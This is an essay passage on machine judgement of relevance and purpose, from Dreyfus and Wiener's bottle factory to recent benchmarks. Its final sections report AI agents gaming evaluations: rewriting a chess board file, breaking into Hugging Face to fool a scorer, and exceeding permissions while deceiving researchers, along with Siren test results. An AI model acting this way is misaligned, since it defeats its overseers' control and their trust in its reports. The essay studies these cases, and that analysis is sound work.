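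The sentence is in the present tense, so Dreyfus had a case, but he made predictions elsewhere. He wrote that programmers were near the limit of what they could achieve, and that significant progress in two of his four areas of intelligent activity would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort". He put chess and go in one of those two areas. Digital computers beat the world chess champion in 1997 and one of the best go players in 2016. By Papert's account, Dreyfus also expected little further progress in recognising faces or translating languages. Ordinary phones now do both.

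Dreyfus's prediction about chess failed partly because he had misclassified the game by his own standards. Chess has too many sequences of moves to examine, but its rules settle which facts can matter. The goldenrod example has the opposite difficulty, since there are only a few horses to choose from but no rules limit which facts might be relevant. Greenblatt's program showed that Dreyfus was a poor judge of chess programs, but it gave no evidence about whether a machine could pick a horse.

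### Reckoning, judgement and being alive

Later critics of AI have tended to drop the predictions and keep the idea that relevance depends on having something at stake. In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished "reckoning" from "judgment". Reckoning is the calculating and pattern-matching that computers do extremely well. Judgment also requires a commitment to the world that the calculations are about. Someone with judgment can tell a description from the thing it describes, and takes responsibility for getting the thing right. For example, a navigation program reckoning from its map may tell a driver to cross a bridge that has collapsed. The driver stops because she cares about the river itself rather than the map.

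Smith asks for more than the ability to decide what is worth having or doing. People can also tell what matters without caring about it. A bored nurse may still notice that a patient's rash started after a new medicine. Smith could reply that she holds herself to a professional standard even when she is bored. He would then need to show that a system without any commitment would miss the connection. If it wouldn't, his distinction doesn't show that the system can't find the relevant fact, though it is still a good reason not to leave the system in charge of the ward.

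Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, make the stronger claim that recognising relevance isn't computation. They argue that every organism, even a bacterium, does it and that no algorithm can. An algorithm operates in a "small world", where somebody has already defined the problem and the symbols. Organisms live in a "large world" of vague and incomplete cues, which they have to turn into definite problems before any rule of inference applies. A cue is relevant to an organism if it affects the organism's own goals, which come ultimately from having to keep itself alive. An algorithm has no such goals, so nothing is good or bad for it, and Jaeger and colleagues conclude that it never encounters the problem of relevance.

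An online review, also titled *Naturalizing relevance realization*, objects that Jaeger and colleagues consider only the standard kind of computation, which Turing defined in 1936, and that their argument might not apply to other kinds. This objection has little bearing on language models, because they run on standard computers.

A better objection is that they define relevance as relevance to the organism's own goals, so almost by definition nothing is relevant to a machine without goals. Such a machine may still tell what is relevant to somebody else, as the estate agent does when choosing a family's house. Nicolson wanted a machine that could tell what was useful to people.

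The "small world" also confines a language model less than the term suggests. A model has a fixed vocabulary of words and pieces of words, but a typewriter has a more or less fixed set of characters, and people have used typewriters to describe all sorts of muddled situations. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that the muddle is in the reader's mind, not in the typewriter. If so, the way to find out whether a model is more like the reader is to give it a muddled situation and see what it does.

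### What happens when someone adds an irrelevant fact

Language models weigh the relevance of words using numbers adjusted during training, not written rules. As a model processes a text, it repeatedly assigns a weight to each earlier word. It does this by scoring the words, raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, and dividing each result by the total. Suppose one relevant word scores 2 and the rest score 0. The relevant word gets 42% of the weight among ten irrelevant words, but only 7% among a hundred. If training had raised its score to 6, it would get 80% even among a hundred.

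Dennett wanted a machine that could ignore what is irrelevant. The model never ignores a word completely, but it also doesn't get stuck like R2D1, because it computes all the weights together and very fast. How well this works depends on whether training has produced good scores.

Researchers have tested this by adding irrelevant facts to problems. In 2023 Freda Shi and colleagues found that a single irrelevant sentence made the models of the time much worse at school arithmetic. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported that such additions lowered accuracy by up to 65%. In their best-known problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

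Newer models are much harder to distract with puzzles of this kind. *QMFOL* (2026) added up to 20 irrelevant rules to problems in formal logic. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 lost relatively little accuracy, while the older Qwen3 32B lost 26%. Making the problems longer without adding such rules had very little effect, so the rules themselves caused the drop in accuracy. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) kept a deduction at four steps and surrounded it with irrelevant rules. Most of the openly available models handled 32 of them, and two small ones, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3.5 9B, made no mistakes even with 128. But DeepSeek-R1 14B's accuracy fell to 65% with 64.

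Models from 2025 did worse on more varied tasks. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) used eleven sets of tasks, including answering questions from documents, competition mathematics and serving a shop's customers. They added a random document, an unrelated conversation, or "hard" distractors, which another model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table gives average scores out of 100.

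| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Unrelated conversation | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |

Lee and colleagues report falls of up to 80%, but that figure comes from a small model and uses the harmonic mean, a kind of average that a single very low score can drag down. The model scored only 0.8 on the shop task with hard distractors. Its ordinary average across the eleven sets fell from 48.5 to 26.8, still a large drop of 45%.

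The losses were also uneven. With hard distractors, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only from 87.7 to 83.2 in competition mathematics, but from 74.8 to 25.2 in serving the shop's customers. Dreyfus would have expected this difference. A competition problem contains everything that matters and usually nothing else, so a solver can safely ignore anything added to it, whereas a customer may mention something in passing that changes what the shop should do.

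Tools such as a document search improved the models' results when nothing had been added but worsened them when something had. Lee and colleagues think this is because an agent tends to treat whatever a tool returns as reliable and then bases its next steps on it.

Training helped somewhat. The researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen3 4B, for right answers to problems with distractors, and its average score with hard distractors rose from 24.6 to 31.5. When they also rewarded it for identifying the helpful information in its working, the average reached 33.4. Nobody wrote a rule for recognising a distractor, although people did mark which information was helpful by adding it to the problems.

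All these tests are harder on the models than they look, because people who mention a fact usually have a reason, and listeners rely on that. Someone told about five small kiwis may well wonder whether Oliver threw them away. In another respect the tests are too easy. Even with extra facts added, a problem still lists everything the model has to consider, whereas the man laying the table has to notice the smell without being told about it.

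### Whether success without a body refutes Dreyfus

Language models can also bring in facts that nobody mentioned. If a model is told only that someone is laying the table and smells burning, it will suggest looking in the oven. The model has no body, doesn't need to eat, and runs on a digital computer. Dreyfus concluded that a digital computer couldn't do this in an unrestricted situation. That conclusion is false for situations that people describe in words, even though models sometimes get such things wrong.

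His argument fails at the fourth premise, that a computer needs rules to tell it which facts are relevant. The regress in the fifth premise begins only if the computer needs such rules. The weight a model gives each word depends on the whole text it is reading, so a mention of the neighbours' barbecue can change its answer even if it has no rule about barbecues.

The third premise, that people find what is relevant through their bodies and needs, may still be true. Dennett used the term "cognitive wheel" for a design that does a mental job well by means unlike anything in living things, as a cart's wheels are unlike a horse's legs. If a model finds relevant facts in such a way, its success shows that the job doesn't require a body, but it doesn't show how people do it.

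Dreyfus's defenders can say that the model got its sense of relevance from people, who do have bodies. People who write about a smell of burning mention ovens and not forks because they have burnt their own dinners, so the training text had been sorted for relevance before any model processed it. This is probably right, and it explains how a machine could acquire the ability without needs of its own, much as someone who has never been to sea can learn from sailors' books which clouds to worry about. But it doesn't save the claim that the ability would require a different sort of computer.

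It also suggests where models should have trouble. Writers seldom put an unrelated conversation in the middle of a customer's request, so ordinary text gives a model little practice at ignoring one, and Lee and colleagues found that models did this badly. A kitchen that nobody has described should be harder still. Pictures are closer to that case, since a photograph of the table shows the forks whether or not they matter. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. Those trained to reason at length generally mentioned irrelevant details more often than the models they were built from, and such details appeared much more often in wrong answers than in right ones. Once a model had picked out an irrelevant detail, it often treated it as evidence.

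## Having purposes, and having the right ones

A thing is useful only for some purpose. The man laying the table goes to the oven when he smells burning because he wants his dinner. If he wanted the house to burn down, he would welcome the smell and stay where he was. So anyone who complains that a machine can't tell the useful from the useless has to explain whose purpose counts. Peirce was content for machines to serve people's purposes and have none of their own. Geoffrey Jefferson thought this lack of purposes showed how far machines were from having minds.

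### A machine that takes no pleasure in its successes

Jefferson, the professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, gave the lecture "The Mind of Mechanical Man" in London on 9 June 1949, five weeks before Nicolson's column. Turing quoted its best-known passage in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Jefferson would not agree that a machine equals a brain until a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. He said no mechanism could feel "pleasure at its successes, grief when its valves fuse", or be angry or depressed when it couldn't get what it wanted.

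Turing replied that nobody can observe another person's feelings either. By Jefferson's standard, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. People avoid this difficulty by politely assuming that everyone thinks. Turing suggested questioning a machine about its sonnet, as an examiner would, and he expected Jefferson to accept good enough answers.

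This reply is about consciousness and doesn't explain how anything could count as a success for a machine. Turing dealt with that later in the paper, when he described how to teach a machine by rewards and punishments. A reward signal makes the machine more likely to repeat what it has just done, and a punishment signal makes it less likely to. He pointed out that these definitions don't presuppose any feelings.

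Jefferson had almost granted this when he allowed, in a parenthesis, that a machine might artificially *signal* pleasure, which he called an easy contrivance. The contrivance may be enough for learning. A signal meaning "more like that" can steer a machine towards useful results whether or not the machine enjoys them, as long as somebody sends the signal at the right moments.

### Appetites

Turing and Jefferson met at the BBC on 10 January 1952, with Max Newman and the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who chaired the discussion. The introduction to the printed text, Turing and Braithwaite's *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), describes it as the earliest known recorded discussion of artificial intelligence. Jefferson had moved some way from his earlier argument that no machine could feel grief when its valves fuse. He now argued that worries about earning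 a living, paying taxes and getting food one likes are an important part of human thinking, and that a machine has no environment that puts this kind of pressure on it.

Braithwaite turned this into a question about learning. He said that people notice what interests them, and that their interests come largely from appetites, desires and drives. A machine meant to learn from its surroundings as people do might therefore need something corresponding to appetites. Dreyfus later made a similar claim about needs and relevance, but Braithwaite's version allows that an engineer could supply this counterpart to appetites.

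One had already done so on a small scale. The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter had built electric "tortoises" in Bristol that rolled about the floor. A tortoise approached moderate light and turned away from very bright light, such as the lamp in its hutch. As its battery ran down, its circuits became less sensitive, so the lamp no longer drove it away. It then rolled into the hutch and touched the contacts that recharged it.

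According to the psychologist Steven Pinker, a system has a purpose if the difference between its present state and a goal state guides what it does. By that definition the tortoise would have a purpose, and so would a thermostat that switches the heating on at 17 degrees because someone has set it to 20. Jefferson would have objected, fairly, that neither device minds failing.

But seeking electricity doesn't make a tortoise any better at judging what is useful to people. It gives the machine a purpose of its own. If its battery runs low while it is carrying someone's tea, it will go to its hutch to recharge instead of delivering the tea. To do useful work for people, a machine needs to be guided by *their* purposes, which somebody has to put into it. By 1960 Norbert Wiener was more worried about how people would do that than about whether they could.

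### The bottle factory

Wiener had already seen the danger in 1949, the year of Jefferson's lecture and Nicolson's column. He wrote an essay for The New York Times, *The Machine Age* (Wiener, 1949), which stayed unpublished in an archive until a scholar found it in 2012. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes his prediction that machines will do whatever people ask, "not what we ought to ask them to do".

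The full argument came in a lecture to American scientists in December 1959, which Wiener (1960) published as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. It goes roughly like this:

1. A machine that learns can adopt strategies that its programmers did not foresee.
2. It may work so fast that people understand what it is doing only after it has done it.
3. So they can't rely on stopping it in time.
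4. So before they start it, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Unsaleable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If the factory makes 100,000 bottles a week and customers buy 70,000, he will have 780,000 left after twenty-six weeks. No part of the machinery has failed, and the factory has performed very well on productivity, the measure he gave it.

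The owner could change the measure, but a program that maximises sales may sell every bottle below cost, and one that maximises this year's profit may neglect the furnaces to save money. Each measure is close enough to what he wants to work well for a while. But he also wants to have a factory next year and customers who trust him, and he never thought to mention either.

Wiener's example of war illustrates the second step better than the factory does, because a factory owner would notice the bottles filling his warehouse within weeks. Wiener expected people to train machines on war games, since nobody could collect enough experience of nuclear war to learn from. If the rules for winning the game don't match what a country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. A game might, for instance, award points for destroying enemy bases and deduct none for losing one's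 own cities. In a real war, there might be no time to notice the mistake.

### Samuel's reply

Wiener's main evidence that machines can outdo their makers was the IBM draughts program, but Arthur Samuel, who wrote it, disagreed with him. Samuel replied in Science in September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints parts of the reply. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people put in comes out. In his view, any intentions it appears to have are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules.

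Samuel had the stronger argument about will. Wiener had compared an intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave in a Roman household, and argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience don't go together. A slave resists because he has a life he would rather be leading. Wiener's article doesn't show that a machine would acquire such a life by becoming more efficient. In 1952 Wiener had agreed with Samuel about this. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes an earlier paper in which Wiener said that the danger of machines came from "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not from any independent will.

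That earlier remark summarizes the bottle factory example well, and Samuel's reply doesn't address it. The example doesn't require the machine to have a will. The owner intended maximum production, and the program derived subsidiary intentions from that, such as running the night shift and ignoring the full warehouse. These intentions bankrupt the owner, and they arise in the way Samuel says a machine's intentions do.

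Wiener was also right to reject the saying that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in. Turing had already answered Hartree on this, and Samuel's program had found weights that Samuel did not know. The saying remained popular. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, told readers of Fortune that a computer can follow instructions to compare, assess and then judge, but that its conclusions are still logical consequences of its data and program. That is true, but the owner may never have worked out that 780,000 bottles was one of those consequences.

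Samuel added that anyone who disagreed with him must either believe in magic or think that man's will is an illusion and his actions are as mechanical as a machine's. This leaves out people who believe that human actions have physical causes but that the will is real. It also makes the dispute depend on free will, a question the owner of a bottle factory doesn't need to settle.

Samuel's view may at least settle who is to blame. *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* argues that as long as people outside a machine supply its rules and its means of getting new ones, they remain fully responsible for what it does. The owner may well be wholly responsible for his bottles. Wiener would have agreed, and would have advised him to think harder before starting the factory.

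Samuel's predictions held up for a long time. In 1981 he called Wiener's fears an almost paranoid obsession and largely unjustified, since computers had done a great deal of good. Most computers also still produced a result for a person to act on, rather than acting on their own, so anyone who had given one the wrong purpose could usually discard the result.

### Decisions that people should keep

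Wiener advised putting the right purpose into the machine. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that even the right purpose would not be enough for some decisions. In 1966 he had published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. He was dismayed that people confided in it, and more dismayed that some psychiatrists looked forward to computers that would treat several hundred patients an hour.

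Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argues that people ought not to give certain tasks to computers, whether or not computers could do them. John McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum considered the question itself obscene. He argued that what a computer can do is a technical matter and doesn't settle what anyone should have it do.

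The book makes two claims that are easy to confuse because Weizenbaum believed both. One is that since nobody knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". This is Nicolson's reason for keeping EDSAC away from anything important. The word "now" matters because the reason would no longer apply if somebody built a wise computer.

His other claim would still hold. He objected to replacing a person with a computer wherever the work involves respect, understanding or love between people. On this view, a prisoner asking for parole should have his case decided by somebody who can imagine being in prison, can explain the decision to him, and has to live with having made it. A more accurate program wouldn't make up for the lack of such a person, just as a son too busy to visit his mother doesn't make up for it by sending a better conversationalist.

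This protects the second claim from the kind of defeat that Dreyfus suffered at chess, but defending it can mean accepting more mistakes. Suppose judges make the wrong decision about parole in 300 cases out of 1,000, and a program in 250. Keeping the judges means fifty more mistakes for every thousand prisoners, some of which keep harmless people locked up. Weizenbaum's defender has to say that a human hearing justifies the extra mistakes, and how many would be too many. Plenty of people would accept some loss of accuracy in sentencing, but hardly anybody would in reading X-rays, since patients mainly want to know whether the bone is broken.

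McCarthy reviewed the book and called it moralistic and incoherent. It is moralistic, since its point is a moral one. The charge of incoherence has some merit where the book doesn't separate its two claims, because a reader can't tell whether evidence of a wiser computer would change Weizenbaum's mind. Such evidence wouldn't change his mind about the second claim.

### Can a very intelligent machine have a stupid goal?

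In his 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will", the philosopher Nick Bostrom denied that a really intelligent machine would know better than to act like Wiener's bottle factory. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

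"More or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system can't have a goal too complicated for it to represent, and a system whose goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

Samuel's draughts program shows how a machine can have a purpose without having the right one. Reversing the sign of its score makes it play to lose, but it still searches just as deeply, and no increase in speed would make it check whether losing is the right goal.

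The main objection is that some goals are unintelligent. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain like anyone else, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He may plan brilliantly, yet something seems wrong with his reason. If it is a fact that agony is worth avoiding, or that a million useless bottles are not worth making, a sufficiently intelligent being ought to discover it and change its aims.

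Bostrom replies that people may call such a being irrational, but it will still be good at prediction and planning, which are the abilities that make it powerful. He also thinks that even if grasping a moral fact normally motivates whoever grasps it, somebody could build an agent with a stronger desire that overrode that motivation.

Bostrom's thesis depends on his narrow definition of intelligence, and an objector will say that the definition leaves out the best part, judgement about what is worth having. If intelligence included that judgement, nothing that devoted itself to making useless bottles would count as very intelligent, and the thesis would be false. But the factory would go on making bottles under either definition. The dispute is partly about a word. The old distinction between capability and judgement remains however the word is defined, and a great deal of capability doesn't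 guarantee any judgement.

The thesis is also only about what is possible, not how likely it is. Developers train a language model on human writing and then reward it for being helpful, so its goals are not drawn at random from all possible goals. Whatever steers the model is also mixed up with what it knows, so there is no separate part, like the scoring rule in a draughts program, where someone could change a sign. A person can therefore accept Bostrom's thesis entirely and still expect most such systems to have fairly reasonable aims, or reject it and still worry about the aims of the next system.

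### Knowing what is useful and doing it

Nicolson complained that EDSAC could not tell what was useful. Suppose that it could. It might still not have done the useful thing.

Knowing what is useful to people is different from being disposed to act for their benefit. A burglar usually has a sound idea of what a family values, but he uses it to choose what to take. A new assistant who is eager to help may tidy away the papers his employer needs. EDSAC had neither the knowledge nor the disposition. Language models have a good deal of the knowledge, and one that reads about Wiener's factory can easily explain that the owner didn't want 780,000 unsold bottles. It might still not stop the machines if it were running the factory, and somebody has to watch what it does to find out, because asking for its opinion is a weak test.

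*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) summarises an experiment by Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Palisade told models to win a chess game against Stockfish, a program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 never won by ordinary play, but in 88% of its runs it tampered with the game, for example by editing the file that stored the board position. An older model, o1-preview, attempted similar tampering in 36% of 123 runs.

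If winning is all that counts, this is easy to understand:

1. A win is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0.
2. Playing properly against Stockfish never wins, so it is worth 0 on average.
3. Changing the board works at least some of the time, so it is worth more than 0.
4. The better strategy, by that measure, is therefore to change the board.

The instruction left out the words "by playing chess". People often omit such words because listeners supply them. A model that can explain how a bishop moves was trained on enough text to learn that chess players don't rewrite the position, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

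The model was alone with a computer and had been ordered to beat an opponent that was too strong for it. A clever student in that position might decide that the task was a riddle and that the examiner wanted them to find the trick. This makes the test weaker evidence of a bad disposition than the 88% suggests. The test still has some value, because people will also give models impossible tasks in earnest, usually without realising it.

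### What seemed to drive the agents in July 2026

OpenAI did this by accident in July 2026. It was testing agents on cybersecurity problems, some of which had no legitimate solution, and hundreds of agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines, among other things, why the agents did it.

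Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check whether they had reached them by the intended route. They wanted to learn enough about the scorer to fool it. They went to enormous trouble over this check, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put it in.

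This is close to Wiener's colourful imitation. OpenAI wanted to know how good the agents were at a certain kind of work, and used a passing score as the measure. The agents pursued the score in ways that revealed very little about their ability to do the work, though OpenAI inadvertently learned a great deal else about them.

The agents' written reasoning shows that some of them recognised the attack lay outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway, so ignorance doesn't explain their behaviour. But Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the report's title, says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Their attempts at concealment were mostly aimed at the scorer.

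Some agents took risks with their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to get information for the others, which fits less well with a simple pursuit of the score. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) says that she had not expected this, and that agents often helped their peers when it did nothing for their own results. She regards the incident as a grave warning about what later systems may do. A commenter on her essay wondered whether "rogue agency" was the right description, since a system trying very hard to finish a task may find it useful to communicate, hide things and influence the evaluator. This explains most of what happened, but it explains less well why some agents gave up their own chances, unless training had taught them to treat the group's success as their own.

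All of this evidence about motives is indirect, because it comes largely from what the agents wrote while working, and written reasoning may not reveal everything that determined an action. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to other AI systems. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk told reporters that these systems were very credulous and were often swayed by the agents' own reasoning. OpenAI also set the terms of the inquiry and limited it to a short period around the attack. But the finding about the scorer rests on a lot of material, and it surprised at least one of the people who made it, which counts slightly in its favour.

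### Persistence, and keeping to the job

In late September OpenAI dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays reports that the model had gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests and tried to deceive researchers. In Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explains that the model fell short of the company's standard for staying within the limits and permissions it had been given and for honestly reporting what it had done.

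According to Origo, the trouble arose partly because OpenAI had improved the model by designing it to work more independently and to persist when it met an obstacle. Persistence is useful when the obstacle is a mistake in a program, but it is a serious fault when the obstacle is a refusal of permission. A system therefore has to recognise when somebody has put an obstacle there on purpose, and give that more weight than finishing the task.

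More capable models are not necessarily worse at this. Origo reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, kept to more of its limits than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some measures then got worse again in GPT-6.1. OpenAI was trying to make each new model more capable, so these two changes are what one would expect if restraint and capability can vary separately, though they are too few to establish a trend.

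Models from developers other than OpenAI have also exceeded their instructions. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported on tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 earlier incidents in which agents from several developers acted against their users' intentions. METR wants investigators to find out what "motives" lay behind the worst cases and how training produced them. It sensibly puts the word in inverted commas. An engineer can ask what a system's behaviour tends to bring about, and which rewards made it behave that way, without assuming that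 it feels the pleasure and grief Jefferson described.

In November Anthropic published results from Siren, a set of more than 1,700 simulated situations in which an agent has a routine job and could get something helpful by overstepping its boundaries. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that Anthropic's recent models clearly misused what they found in 0.6% to 1.6% of cases, compared with 12.7% and 25.8% for two earlier ones. The recent models looked or reached beyond the boundary in 21% to 32% of cases. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that that rate fell to about 2% or less when the instructions described the boundary and its rules.

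Wiener had warned that results would be unsatisfactory wherever people communicated their purpose incompletely, and the effect of simply stating the rules suggests that much of this overstepping happened for that reason. The agents at Hugging Face are a different case, since some of them had recognised that they were out of bounds. A clearer explanation fixes a misunderstanding, but it would not stop an agent that already knows it is out of bounds.

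Anthropic says that the Siren figures don't estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary use, and that it can't fully explain the improvement. The models often suspected that they were being tested, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed signs of suspicion in 67% of the situations. Anthropic can't tell whether this suspicion made them overstep less, so the low figures may partly reflect how the models behave when they think somebody is watching.
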